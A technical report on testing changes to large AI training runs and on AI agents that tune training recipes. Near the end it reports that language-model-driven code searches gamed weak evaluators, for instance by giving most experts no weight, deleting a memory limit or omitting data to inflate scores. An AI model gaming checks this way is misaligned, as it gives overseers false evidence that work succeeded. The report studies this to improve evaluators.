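Other providers had few GPUs to rent in 2026. The price table in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows on-demand H100s at $2.20 to $3.00 an hour in January and "Sold Out" from February to April. The posted price was a poor predictor of the shortage, because providers rarely change it and instead run out of machines. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left. Clusters with tens of thousands of GPUs mostly go to AI companies on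 contracts of four or five years.

SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find GPUs to rent and sells price data, so it has some interest in describing the market as tight. But other reports also describe a tight market. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer in China who, in early September 2026, offered up to 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a three-month rental and found no machines. The average rent in the region later that month was 82,500 yuan. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said AWS had largely sold out of large committed capacity through 2027.

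Even at companies with huge clusters, production jobs leave each developer only tens or hundreds of GPUs, which Xi and colleagues attribute to the competition to release new models every three to six months. An engineer can write and check a change quickly, but has to wait for a large deployment to find out whether it works at scale, and the rental price of the GPUs doesn't account for this delay.

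### How ByteDance changes a run in progress

Putting the change into the production run avoids the search for a second cluster. Wan and colleagues also argue that a months-long run needs continuous tuning at full scale. ByteRobust handles such changes in this order:

1. *Choose the moment.* An urgent change, such as a bug fix, stops the run immediately. A new optimisation or software version waits for the next failure, when the job has to restart anyway. If no failure comes within a set time, for example 24 hours, ByteRobust applies the change without one.
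2. *Replace the code in place.* The job keeps its machines and software environment, and ByteRobust records the change so that engineers can trace or repeat it.
3. *Repeat some steps.* Engineers may repeat several steps with the new code to check that the losses match exactly.
4. *Look for the cause of a crash.* If the log points to a simple programming error in a particular module, ByteRobust reverts the code at once. Otherwise it tests the hardware and removes any faulty machines it finds. If the tests find nothing, it restarts the job unchanged.
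5. *Revert the code.* If the job still fails, ByteRobust returns to the earlier version. If that version runs, the system blames the new code, and the engineers responsible examine it while training continues.

If the old code fails as well, ByteRobust starts the two-phase replay that searches for a faulty machine.

The 24-hour limit matters more for smaller jobs. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job on 16,384 GPUs almost never runs for a whole day without a failure. A job on 1,000 GPUs has a 62% chance of running that long without one, and in that case the change would force an extra restart.

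A successful return to the old code doesn't prove that the new code caused the crash. Suppose a defective chip crashes the job in half of all restarts. Even if the new code is correct, the old code has a 50% chance of starting normally, and ByteRobust would then identify the change as the cause. The engineers would search for a bug that doesn't exist while the defective chip stayed in the job.

The automatic checks also detect only large problems: crashes, NaN values and fivefold jumps in the loss or the gradients. A change that makes every step 2% slower would probably stay in the run until an engineer compared the step times.

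### How often engineers change a live run

Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts across 778,135 training jobs in three months, or one restart per 81 jobs. ByteDance's platform handled about 8,500 jobs a day, so most of them must have been small or short, which makes this average a poor guide to large runs.

A ByteDance job on about 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in ten days, an average of one every 8.6 hours. Some of the interruptions came from faults and others from deliberate changes. At Llama 3's failure rate, a job that size would have about five failures in ten days. Unless ByteDance's machines were much less reliable than Meta's, engineers probably made most of these restarts deliberately.

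Wan and colleagues also give a breakdown for two production jobs on 9,600 GPUs, a dense model (one without experts) and a mixture-of-experts model:

| | Dense model, three months | Mixture-of-experts model, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Failures resolved by removing machines | 143 | 80 |
| Restarts for code or data changes | 20 | 31 |
| Returns to earlier code | 12 | 14 |
| Increase in MFU over the first version | 25% | 58% |

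The mixture-of-experts job needed a change about once a day, compared with once every four or five days for the dense job. Its engineers had to write more of their own optimisations, while engineers on the dense job could use methods that others had already refined.

The MFU gains show that live changes can be very valuable, although both jobs began with simple code that had a lot of room for improvement. On average, each restart raised MFU by only 1.1% in the dense job and 1.5% in the other. But MFU rose in a few clear jumps, so some changes helped much more than average and others helped little or not at all. Engineers could easily see the jumps but would have had trouble telling whether the smaller changes helped.

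The share of changes that failed could be much lower than the roughly one half you get by dividing the returns to earlier code by the restarts. One restart can contain several changes, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the 20 and 31 restarts include changes that were held until a failure.

Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, reverting the code resolved 9.20% of failures. This is the share of failures that bad code probably caused, not the share of changes that were bad. It excludes code that made training slower or slightly wrong without stopping it.

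### How many restarts are useful for testing

The Llama 3 405B run had about eight unexpected interruptions a day, and engineers could install a change during any of the restarts without an extra stop. Other clusters offer fewer of these opportunities. At ByteDance, a dense job had fewer than two failures a day and a mixture-of-experts job had about three.

Not all of these restarts produce a useful test. A bad machine may have caused the failure, and the system replaces it before the job resumes. If the new code arrives at the same time and training becomes 2% faster, the code may have helped, or the old machine may have been slow. In the 19 large jobs, 22.70% of failures went away after a plain restart on the same machines. At eight failures a day, that leaves fewer than two restarts a day in which only the code changes.

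Several teams may also be waiting for the same restart to add their changes. Suppose one change makes training 2% faster and another makes it 1% slower. The job speeds up by about 1%, so engineers may keep both and never find the harmful one. If the job crashes with both changes in place, reverting to the earlier version removes both, and the teams still have to find out which one caused the crash.

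Restarting the run with a single change still gives only one before-and-after comparison, and the two versions train on different text. If run averages vary by 1%, the engineer can reliably detect only gains of about 4% or more.

Engineers can avoid much of this confusion by restarting the job deliberately instead of waiting for a failure. After a machine swap, they can let the old version run for half an hour, save a checkpoint and restart with the new one. If the extra restart takes 65 seconds on 16,384 GPUs, it uses about 300 GPU-hours, which costs $700 at the contract price. Waiting for a failure to avoid that expense makes little sense if it ruins the comparison. Waiting makes more sense when restarts are slow. A ten-minute restart of Meta's 100,000-GPU job uses nearly 17,000 GPU-hours.

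A team with quick restarts could run a proper experiment inside the production job by switching repeatedly between the two versions. Detecting a 1% gain takes 32 half-hour runs, and the 31 restarts between them use about 9,200 GPU-hours. The rest is training the company wanted to do anyway. The same experiment on a dedicated cluster uses about 275,000 GPU-hours.

This works only if both versions can read the same checkpoints and nobody makes other changes for about 17 hours. The team also has to discard the slow steps after each restart and check that the text in the two sets of runs is similar enough. With 768-second restarts, the compute required rises to 108,000 GPU-hours and much of the advantage disappears.

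### What a bad change can cost

A change that crashes the production job immediately does limited damage, because engineers can restart the job with the old code from a recent checkpoint. If the restart takes half an hour, 16,384 GPUs lose about 8,200 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of what the short dedicated test uses.

A slowdown can cost more because it is harder to notice. If a change makes training 2% slower and nobody notices for a week, the job loses about 55,000 GPU-hours, or $129,000 at the contract price.

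Wrong results are the most expensive outcome. If engineers discover after two days that a change has been corrupting the gradients, they may have to go back to a checkpoint from before the change and repeat 786,000 GPU-hours of training. That costs $1.85 million at the contract price, twice as much as a one-day dedicated test. Bugs can also go unnoticed for much longer. In the GPT-4.5 run, engineers found the torch.sum bug only when training was about 40% complete.

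A dedicated test is worthwhile if the training time a bug would waste, multiplied by the chance of that bug, exceeds the time the test takes. For a bug that would waste two days of training, a one-day test is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%. The short test, which takes about two and a quarter hours, is worthwhile from about 5%. Both figures assume that the test would reveal the bug, but a bug that takes two days to appear in production would probably not appear in a two-hour test. Small-scale correctness checks come first because they can reduce the risk of a bug with far less compute.

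| | Dedicated full-scale test | Change in the live run |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 37,000 GPU-hours for a short comparison, 275,000 to detect a 1% gain | about 300 GPU-hours per quick restart |
| Evidence | controlled comparisons and deliberate faults, but only for hours or days | real conditions for weeks, but other things change at the same time |
| Damage if the change is bad | the test fails and the production model is safe | lost training time, and possibly a corrupted model |

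### Matching the test to the change

*Kernels and communication settings* are usually best tried in the live run once they have passed the small tests. Engineers can put the change behind a flag and turn it off at the next restart. If the new version adds numbers in the same order as the old one, they can also repeat a few steps and check that the results match exactly.

A new parallelism scheme is harder to try this way, because the losses usually no longer match bit for bit and every rank has to load a checkpoint that is divided differently. A good time to try one is when the layout has to change anyway. At ByteDance, for example, training goes through several stages, and the number of machines grows when the model starts to learn from longer texts. A team can also test the scheme before the production run starts, when the cluster is ready and a test doesn't interrupt any training.

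For a new communication library, a short dedicated test is worth the money if the library has never connected as many ranks as the live run uses. The test only has to show that the job starts and completes some steps, so an hour may be enough. Engineers can then measure small differences in step time in the live run.

Changes to checkpointing are risky in a live run because engineers rely on checkpoints to undo other mistakes. If the new code writes damaged checkpoints, a team may discover the problem only when it needs to restore one. The team should therefore keep saving in the old format as well until it has loaded several new checkpoints on other machines and continued training from them. Saving twice takes some time, but much less than redoing days of lost training.

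Engineers can test *failure recovery* using the faults that occur anyway in the live run. Detecting a 20% fall in recovery time takes about 35 faults per version, and the Llama 3 run would have produced that many in four and a half days. Real faults vary more than deliberate ones, so the comparison may need more of them. Engineers also need to know what happens when a whole rack or a copy of the model fails. Few companies would cause such a failure in a production run, so this needs a short dedicated experiment like Meta's on 98,000 GPUs.

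## What automated agents have achieved in tuning and testing

To tune a training job, an engineer repeatedly picks a setting, launches the job, reads the logs and decides what to try next. Several companies now give part of this work to AI agents, which are language models that can run commands, read the results and choose the next step. So far these agents mostly look for faster training recipes, and most of their measured gains come from jobs on 8 to 128 GPUs.

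### How Amazon's agent searches

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATTUNE*, describe an agent that Amazon uses to tune the training of models for its advertising business. ATTUNE starts from a recipe that already works and tries to make it faster. It keeps the model, the data, the batch size and the number format as they are. One search works as follows:

1. The agent reads the step time, memory use and log of the last run. If it can't tell what limits the speed, it records a detailed trace on one rank per pipeline stage.
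2. It writes down which bottleneck the next change should reduce, how, and by how much.
3. It reads the source code behind the setting, because one setting can silently override another.
4. It changes that setting, or several parallelism settings that depend on one another, and launches a short job. In the main tests a job ran for 14 steps, and only the last ten counted.
5. Fixed scripts outside the agent calculate the throughput, charge the GPU-hours to a budget and decide whether the new recipe is the best so far.

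The search runs without supervision. Any question from the agent triggers an instruction to use the default and record the assumption. The agent can stop early only if it records evidence that further searching would bring no gains.

An agent that tries many equally fast recipes will usually find one that looks a few percent faster by chance. ATTUNE therefore ignores any gain below 3%, or below three times the standard deviation between runs if that is larger. It runs each candidate once and, at the end, remeasures the original and the chosen recipe in random, interleaved order.

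This rule guards against false gains, but it also discards real ones of 1 or 2%. For Llama 3.1 405B on 128 GPUs, run averages varied by 1.29%. Detecting a 1% gain would take about 26 runs of each version, by the formula for speed tests. At 61 GPU-hours per run, those runs would use about 3,200 GPU-hours, more than the 1,850 budgeted for the whole search.

### Large gains from badly matched recipes

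Fan and colleagues tried ATTUNE on eight public recipes. Each of the first four rows of the table is an average of three searches, and each of the others comes from a single search.

| Model | GPUs | Gain in throughput | MFU before | MFU after | GPU-hours per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2 | 64 B200 | 164.2% | 3.2% | 8.5% | 204 |
| GLM-4.5 | 128 B200 | 33.9% | 7.2% | 9.7% | 669 |
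| Llama 3.1 405B | 128 B200 | 6.8% | 22.2% | 23.7% | 394 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 128 H100 | 0% | 26.3% | 26.3% | 173 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64 H100 | 26.4% | 36.4% | 46.0% | 133 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 H100 | 17.4% | 30.1% | 35.3% | 18 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 H100 | 9.9% | 27.9% | 30.7% | 37 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 8 H100 | 7.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 24 |

The two largest gains came from recipes that engineers had written for another setting. The MiniMax-M2 recipe was for reinforcement learning on 128 GPUs, and it kept the optimiser state in CPU memory to save GPU memory. Amazon ran it on 64 GPUs with 180 gigabytes of memory each. In all three searches, the agent used more pipeline stages and moved the optimiser state back to the GPUs. Moving the optimiser state accounts for about a third of the gain.

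The GLM-4.5 recipe was for H100 GPUs, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Amazon ran it on B200s, which have 180 gigabytes each, and the extra memory made faster layouts possible. All three searches ended with a layout that keeps the all-to-all traffic between experts inside one node.

The 164% gain reflects a low starting MFU of 3.2% as well as a capable agent. Even after tuning, the recipe reached an MFU of only 8.5%, far below what Meta achieved with Llama 405B, though the models and hardware differ.

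The recipes for Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x22B came from vendors' benchmarks for the same hardware and left less to gain. But Amazon had moved them to a different training framework, where they reached only 58 to 60% of the vendors' published throughput. Nearly a third of the extra time went on the framework's own work between steps. ATTUNE raised Llama 3.1 405B from 395 to 422 tokens per second per GPU, closing only a tenth of the gap to NVIDIA's published 661.

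NVIDIA's four benchmark recipes, in the bottom half of the table, are a better test of tuning skill because Amazon ran them unchanged in NVIDIA's own framework. The largest gain on these recipes came from dropping context parallelism and switching to a faster attention kernel. However, the team had already used three of the four models while developing or studying ATTUNE.

In Amazon's own production jobs, ATTUNE replaced recipes that the company's experts had tuned. Throughput per GPU rose to 1.7 times its previous level on average across three models, and to 3.9 times in the best case. In that case the new recipe also used half as many GPUs, so the whole job ran about twice as fast. The team had developed ATTUNE on the same three models, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar one.

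The searches are cheap at this size. A search on GLM-4.5 breaks even after 0.9 days of training on 128 GPUs, and one on Llama 3.1 405B after two days. The language model cost about $112 per search on GLM-4.5. Even at the H100 contract price of $2.35 an hour, the 669 GPU-hours would cost about $1,600, so running the jobs accounts for nearly all the expense.

### Why one search did twice as well as the others

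The three searches on GLM-4.5 produced gains of 22.4%, 24.7% and 54.7%. In the most successful search, the agent first moved the all-to-all traffic inside a node. This did not change the speed, so the agent concluded that expert placement didn't matter.

The agent then turned off tensor parallelism, and the job ran out of memory with both 8 and 16 pipeline stages. The agent worked out that each GPU now had to hold activations that tensor parallelism had split across GPUs. It turned on full recomputation, which discards activations and calculates them again in the backward pass. The job then fitted in memory and was the fastest so far.

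Later the agent tried a layout that again sent the all-to-all traffic between nodes, and this run was about 38% slower. Expert placement did matter, but the original recipe had been so slow that the difference didn't show. A setting that an engineer has tested and dismissed may therefore be worth retesting after other changes.

ATTUNE's written instructions tell the agent to retry a layout with memory-saving options before giving up on it. In the other two searches, the agent didn't do this for the layout without tensor parallelism. In one of them, it was following a wrong note from an earlier search. Fan and colleagues checked the notes from earlier searches and found that about a fifth were wrong. A person now reviews each note before later searches can use it.

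### How other tuners did on the same jobs

Fan and colleagues tested four other tuners with the same GPU-hour budget and correctness checks. OptiCo, which is also based on language models, uses four cooperating agents. It launches jobs and learns from the results, but can change only 11 settings. Bayesian optimisation uses the scores of earlier runs to estimate which combination to try next, with no built-in knowledge of how training works. Random search picks combinations without using earlier results.

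| Tuner | Gain on MiniMax-M2 (64 GPUs) | GPU-hours | Gain on GLM-4.5 (128 GPUs) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | 164.2% | 203 | 33.9% | 669 |
| OptiCo | 22.4% | 386 | 0% | 1,407 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 46.6% | 492 | 1.8% | 1,675 |
| Bayesian optimisation with a memory check | 55.5% | 489 | 3.9% | 1,695 |
| Random search | 32.7% | 487 | 7.8% | 1,688 |

OptiCo was at a disadvantage on MiniMax-M2 because its 11 settings don't include moving the optimiser state back to the GPUs. The missing setting doesn't explain its result on GLM-4.5, where OptiCo could have used a layout within 2% of ATTUNE's best but never tried it.

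Bayesian optimisation and random search wasted much of their budget on failed launches. On MiniMax-M2, 53% of Bayesian optimisation's launches failed, as did 67% of random search's. The version with a memory check cut failures to 4% by skipping recipes that wouldn't fit in memory, but it still found much smaller gains than ATTUNE.

ATTUNE's developers ran this comparison themselves, using their own adapter to connect OptiCo to Amazon's software. Each tuner also had only three searches per model. One random search on GLM-4.5 found a gain of 23.4%, more than ATTUNE's least successful search found, so ATTUNE's lead over random search on that model could be due to chance.

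The team tested ATTUNE on eight H200 GPUs with one part removed at a time to find out what makes it work. When ATTUNE could change only OptiCo's 11 settings, its average gain fell from 88.0% to 18.1% on GLM-4.7-Flash, a smaller model, but only from 49.4% to 48.6% on Nemotron-3-Nano. The freedom to change any setting seems to matter much only when the recipe's main problem lies outside the usual list.

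The agent still gained 73.4% and 47.5% without logs and profiles. The team ran five searches per version, so they couldn't rule out chance as the reason the results differed with and without this information. The agent apparently didn't need most of the diagnosis, at least at eight GPUs.

### What ATTUNE's correctness check misses

Some settings make training faster by changing what the model learns. For example, a limit on how many tokens each expert accepts speeds up a mixture-of-experts model by dropping the tokens above the limit. The job doesn't crash, so a tuner that checks only for crashes would accept this setting. ATTUNE has two checks against such settings.

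The first compares the settings of the old and new recipes with a list. It rejects the 182 settings that the team knows will alter training and any combinations that trigger known bugs. It accepts settings known to be harmless and flags unknown ones for a person to review.

The second compares the loss at the first training step. Both recipes start from the same weights and text, and neither has updated the weights yet, so the two losses should differ only because of rounding. Harmless changes shifted this loss by less than 2%, and ATTUNE rejects a recipe if the shift exceeds 5%. A deliberate fault that offset the labels by one token shifted the loss by at least 190%.

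In tests with known answers, ATTUNE accepted all 460 harmless runs and caught all 29 faulty configurations and all five faults in the forward pass. The configuration check can reject only problems already on its list, so its result is less impressive than it sounds. Nineteen of the 29 were uneven pipeline splits that agents had tried in earlier searches, before the team added the problem to the list. In one search, the fastest run used such a split. The loss check would also have caught these splits, since they more than tripled the first loss.

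ATTUNE missed all nine faults that affect the update. The nine covered four kinds of fault, some tested on several models. In one kind, the ranks skipped the gradient exchange for part of the model. Eight faults left the first loss unchanged, because the program calculates that loss before the first update, and the ninth changed it by only 2%.

Fan and colleagues argue that such faults matter less for ATTUNE because it changes settings, not code, but a change of settings can expose a bug already in the code. One of the nine faults was a real bug in their own software, which added certain gradients across tensor-parallel ranks instead of averaging them. The error's size depends on the number of tensor-parallel ranks, which ATTUNE often changes. The team fixed the bug before the searches began.

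Looking at later steps didn't help. Runs of the same recipe on GLM-4.7-Flash differed in loss by up to 16.5% within the first few steps. NVIDIA's standard comparison of loss curves rejected 151 of 702 pairs of runs of that recipe, although nothing had changed between the runs.

Poolside's hash comparison would fill part of the gap by revealing a skipped gradient exchange, provided every copy of the model keeps its own full optimiser state.

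The team also trained one tuned recipe for MiniMax-M2 for 1,000 steps on 64 GPUs. Near the end, its loss differed from the original recipe's by 0.89% on average, about as much as two runs of the tuned recipe differed from each other. The tuned recipe was still 2.66 times as fast as the original. But Fan and colleagues recommend a full training run before a recipe goes into production. They don't claim that a tuned recipe is the best possible or that it would work on another cluster.

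### Searching with a performance model

ATTUNE has to run every candidate on the cluster. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (Raina, Razaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes Primus, an agent from the chip maker AMD that needs at most one node for its search. Primus scores each recipe with a performance model that combines measurements on a few GPUs with calculations for the rest.

Suppose the target job uses 32 GPUs, with four pipeline stages and eight-way expert parallelism. Primus removes the pipeline, which leaves eight GPUs. It then removes expert parallelism and cuts the number of experts to match, so one GPU does the same work as in the full job. It times one layer of each type and calculates the pipeline schedule and the missing communication.

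The search begins with 12 fixed candidates that each change one part of the recipe. Language models then read the scores and propose combinations of these changes. Before testing a recipe, the search estimates its memory use and rejects it if it wouldn't fit, which removed 7 of 30 candidates in AMD's main test.

That test used Mixtral 8x22B on 32 GPUs. Primus predicted that its best recipe would be 41% faster than AMD's published one, and the measured gain was 27%. The new recipe also used 8-bit numbers where the published one used 16-bit, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the number format. Switching formats changes the mathematics of training, and ATTUNE would have rejected it.

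AMD reports that the search took about 30 minutes on one node, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. Primus timed 23 candidates at about 25 GPU-minutes each, which would take about 72 minutes on eight GPUs. Even then, the search would have used less than 10 GPU-hours, while a single ATTUNE run on GLM-4.5 used 63.

Raina and colleagues also ran one of the agent's recipes on 1,024 GPUs to train DeepSeek-V3. The measured speed was within 5% of the prediction. This result tests the performance model, but it doesn't show how much the agent improved the job, because the paper gives no measured speed for any other recipe at that size. A large part of the predicted gain also came from increasing the batch from 4,096 to 32,768 sequences, which changes the mathematics of training as well as its speed.

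AMD measured the speed of seven to nine recipes for each of three models, on 32 or 64 GPUs, to check how well the performance model ranks them. The performance model ranked the fastest recipe first every time. It put two recipes in the wrong order only when their real speeds were within 9% of each other. Primus can therefore find large improvements, but engineers still have to measure small ones on the cluster.

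The quality of the performance model also mattered more than the design of the agent. In another comparison for 32 GPUs, Primus used measurements to find a recipe with a predicted speed of 4,698 tokens per second per GPU. With pure simulation, it reached only 3,445. Claude Code, a general coding agent, reached 4,275 with the same measurements as Primus.

### Whether language models notice a simulator's mistakes

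Primus picks the recipe with the highest predicted speed, so a prediction error can lead to the wrong choice. An experienced engineer might notice that a simulator leaves something out and ask whether the omission matters for the decision. *SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do the same. Its problems concern serving (running a finished model for users), not training.

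In one group of problems, the language model chooses which GPU should generate the answer after another has processed the prompt. Moving the work to a different GPU sends data through a network card that several transfers share. The researchers introduced an error into the simulator by giving each pair of GPUs its own link. With short documents, the transfers may be too small for the error to matter. With long documents, the shared card can become so slow that a different design is best.

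The researchers made seven alterations of this kind and built 29 pairs of problems. Both problems in a pair have the same flaw, the same four designs and the same recommendation from the simulator, but their workloads differ, and the recommendation is right for only one of them. Someone who always follows the simulator therefore scores 50%. Someone who notices the flaw and rejects every recommendation also scores 50% if they pick the right design whenever the recommendation is wrong.

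Thirteen language models attempted each problem three times. They could read the simulator's code, settings and predictions, but couldn't run anything. The table shows the percentage of correct choices for six of the models.

| Model | No simulator | Flawed simulator | Flawed, recommendation right | Flawed, recommendation wrong | Sound simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 34% | 95% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
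| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37% | 86% | 79% | 93% | 100% |
| Grok 4.7 | 30% | 67% | 77% | 56% | 90% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 37% | 66% | 94% | 37% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 63% | 82% | 45% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 27% | 49% | 99% | 0% | 97% |

With a flawed simulator, GPT-6 Astra scored within five points of its result with a sound one, and GPT-6.1 Sol within 14. None of the other 11 models scored above 67%, and most of them trusted the simulator too much. The two best models more often trusted it too little, and GPT-6.1 Sol abandoned a correct recommendation in 18 of 87 attempts.

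Across the 13 models, about a quarter of the answers that identified the flaw still gave the wrong design. When Hwang and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to read the simulator's code and compare it with the system's specification, it identified the flaw in 166 of 174 attempts, up from 112 without that instruction. It then rejected more wrong recommendations but also more right ones, so its correct choices rose only from 110 to 119.

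These problems are probably easier than the ones engineers face with a training simulator. Each problem used a simulator with one added flaw, which a careful reader could find in the code, and the unaltered simulator supplied the correct answer. A training simulator may leave out effects that appear at full scale, such as congestion or a slow node. An agent could see from the code that congestion is left out, but it would need measurements to know how much that matters.

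### Agents that advise engineers

*ASAP* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes three Google agents that work together on training jobs for TPUs. One coordinates the work, one looks for the bottleneck in a recording of the job, and one proposes three new ways to split the model and data. The last agent can look up earlier optimisations and a guide to scaling large models. An engineer then reviews the proposals or tries them on hardware, and makes the final decision.

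The team tested ASAP on three jobs that human experts had already improved. In each case its top proposal matched the experts' layout:

| TPUs | Bottleneck | Proposed change | Result of the experts' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | arithmetic | data parallelism from 8 to 16, splitting of the text from 8 to 4 | 28% less computing time |
| 16 | memory bandwidth | splitting of the model from 1 to 4, splitting of the text from 4 to 1 | 1.43 times the throughput |
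| 256 | communication | splitting of the model from 4 to 2, data parallelism from 4 to 8 | 2.58 times the throughput, together with a larger batch |

The 512-TPU case was already in ASAP's database of past optimisations, so only the other two cases show that ASAP can find a solution that isn't in the database. Three cases are too few to estimate how often its advice is right. The test also measures agreement with experts, so it couldn't show whether ASAP can do better than they did. ASAP applies one layout to the whole model and depends on accurate recordings of the job.

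According to Fan and colleagues, a later Google system called PROMPTS also gives an engineer three recommendations. It checks that they compile but not that the model still learns the same thing.

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes CCL-Search, an agent from Cornell University that proposes a configuration, runs it, records a trace and uses the result to choose the next one. The user sets the goal, such as the shortest step or a balance between speed and cost. CCL-Search publishes every attempt, so others can see how much tuning went into a result.

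In the same benchmark, some parallelism schemes overlap more communication with computation by creating more traffic, and the training step gets longer. Engineers often try to increase this overlap, assuming that it shortens the step. An agent should instead aim for a shorter step and use the overlap only to understand the result.

The choice of training framework can also matter more than its settings. On identical hardware, the best configuration found in one framework was up to three times slower than the best in another. An agent that changes only the settings of one framework can't make up that difference.

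### Small jobs and small models

The largest of these tests used 1,024 GPUs, a sixteenth as many as Meta's cluster for Llama 3 405B, and covered a single recipe. The largest search that ran every candidate at full size used 128 GPUs. A slow node or a hardware failure is much less likely to disturb a measurement on jobs this small than on jobs with thousands of accelerators. The tests also covered only the training step, so they don't show whether agents could test checkpointing or recovery.

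Amazon's engineers also used a coding agent, Claude Code, to write much of ATTUNE itself, including the correctness tools and the scripts that analyse results. The engineers wrote the specifications, then reviewed and tested every change.

Anthropic uses a separate test to measure how much its models can speed up existing training code. The average speed-up rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. But the code trains a small language model, which doesn't need thousands of ranks, so the test doesn't involve stragglers or congested switches.

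A 52-fold speed-up is also possible only if the original code is very inefficient. A production job with an MFU of 40% could run at most 2.5 times as fast on the same hardware, even if the agent removed every source of waste.

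## Whether full-scale testing slows automated systems research

An AI agent may write a change to training software much faster than an engineer, but it can't shorten a full-scale test in the same way. Thirty-two half-hour runs take 16 hours no matter who wrote the code. If every change needs such a test, cluster time could limit how much agents speed up this research.

### The argument that it does

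Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit entire files. Suppose agents like these speed up all the work on a change except its full-scale confirmation. Let f be the share of the change's elapsed time that confirmation takes, and s the speed-up of everything else. Then

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

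This formula is called Amdahl's law. For example, if a change takes ten days and three of them go to full-scale confirmation, f is 0.3, which is an assumed value rather than a measured one. If agents do the other seven days' work ten times as fast, the change takes 3.7 days, a speed-up of about 2.7. Even if they did that work instantly, the three days of confirmation would limit the speed-up to about 3.3.

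The three days include any time spent waiting for the cluster, and agents could make that wait longer. Suppose the cluster completes one test a day on average, and both the arrival of changes and the length of tests vary at random. A change then spends an average of 1/(1 − a) days waiting and being tested, according to a standard queueing formula, where a is the number of new changes per day. That is two days if one change arrives every two days, and ten days if nine arrive every ten days. If more than one arrives per day, the queue keeps growing. A team whose agents nearly double its output could therefore wait five times as long for each result.

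### The case that systems changes are cheap to verify

Cheng, Liu and colleagues at UC Berkeley (2025) take almost the opposite view in *Barbarians at the Gate*. They argue that AI is unusually well suited to research on computer system performance because it is easy to tell whether a change works. An engineer runs the old and new versions on a typical workload and compares the measurements. Correctness is usually easy to check too, for example by confirming that a load balancer has assigned every task. The changed code is often short enough for a person to read. And because simulators take few resources to run, it hardly matters if most candidate changes are useless.

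They tested this with programs that repeatedly ask a language model to rewrite a piece of code, while an evaluator scores each version. The table shows four of the ten tasks in their sequel, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

| Task | Evaluator | Result | Time and cost of a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing experts on GPUs while a model serves users | 168-line simulator | same balance, calculated 13 times as fast | 5 hours, up to $15 |
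| Running jobs on cheap cloud machines that can disappear at any time | simulator from an earlier paper, with recorded availability | 6 to 7% higher savings on average | 5 hours, up to $30 |
| Reordering tables for a language model to read | 200-line simulator | similar reuse of earlier work, reordering 3 to 4 times as fast | 1 hour, up to $20 |
| Ordering database transactions known in advance | simulator in which every operation takes one unit of time | 60% better than the usual method | under 2 hours, up to $20 |

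These are real improvements at very low cost. In the first task, the best program rearranged the experts in 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 milliseconds for an unpublished version from a leading AI company. But none of the tasks involved speeding up a large training job, and the simulators are much simpler than those that predict training speed.

Cheng and colleagues list distributed training on thousands of GPUs among the problems that don't suit their method, because a search can need hundreds or thousands of evaluations. The searches in the sequel used 100 evaluations each. If each evaluation were the short full-scale comparison from the section on live runs, 100 of them would use 3.7 million GPU-hours, or 12% of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. They would occupy 16,384 GPUs for more than nine days.

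The Berkeley researchers also concede that building a cheap but accurate simulator of a complex system is "far from trivial". They find that agents still struggle with changes to several interacting parts, such as protocols that combine network communication with failure detection. Much of the work on failure recovery involves such changes. The researchers agree that full-scale tests are too expensive for an automated search, but it remains an open question how much work on training software can be done without them.

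The team also found that a search can exploit a weak evaluator. In the expert-placement task, one program got a high score for load balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. In a task on placing models on GPUs, a program deleted the memory limit, caught the resulting error and continued. Another program cut the cost of a data transfer by 90% by leaving out some of the data. The team responded with stricter checks and recommends limiting which parts of the code the model can edit. A search could exploit a training simulator that ignores congestion in a similar way, because a scheme that floods the network would look fast.

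Time spent on other research tasks may also limit the speedup. In the researchers' own survey, 31 doctoral students estimated that they spend 21.5% of their research time designing algorithms and 20.1% evaluating them. By the same formula, agents that reduced both to zero would make the whole project only 1.7 times as fast. The possible speedup is probably greater for engineers at a company, who don't have to write papers, but somebody still has to choose the problem and build the evaluator.

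### Fewer full-scale tests for each useful change

Not every candidate change needs a full-scale test. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with a simple cost model, then using simulators, emulators and finally the real system. Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes and the team uses a simulator to pick the best five. The team then emulates those five and runs a full-scale comparison only for the winner. If each emulation takes 340 GPU-hours, the most that PrismLLM used to emulate 8,192 GPUs, the total is about 39,000 GPU-hours, compared with 3.7 million for testing all 100 changes at full scale. The one remaining full-scale test accounts for 96% of the reduced total and still takes as long as before.

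Better screening matters more as agents get faster. If a useful change needs only 1/q as many full-scale tests as before, the formula becomes

speed-up = 1 / (f/q + (1 − f)/s)

For example, a team might need two full-scale tests per useful change because half of its candidates fail at that stage. Perfect screening would make q equal to 2. With f at 0.3, this alone would make the work only 1.2 times as fast. If agents also sped up everything else tenfold, perfect screening would raise the overall speed-up from 2.7 to 4.5.

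Screening also gets harder as agents propose more recipes. If 100 recipes are equally fast and a simulator's errors are independent across recipes with a standard deviation of 2%, the best-looking recipe will appear about 5% faster than the average. Running the simulator again would repeat the same errors. An emulator may catch the mistake because its errors have different causes. Otherwise, the team runs a full-scale test on a recipe with no advantage.

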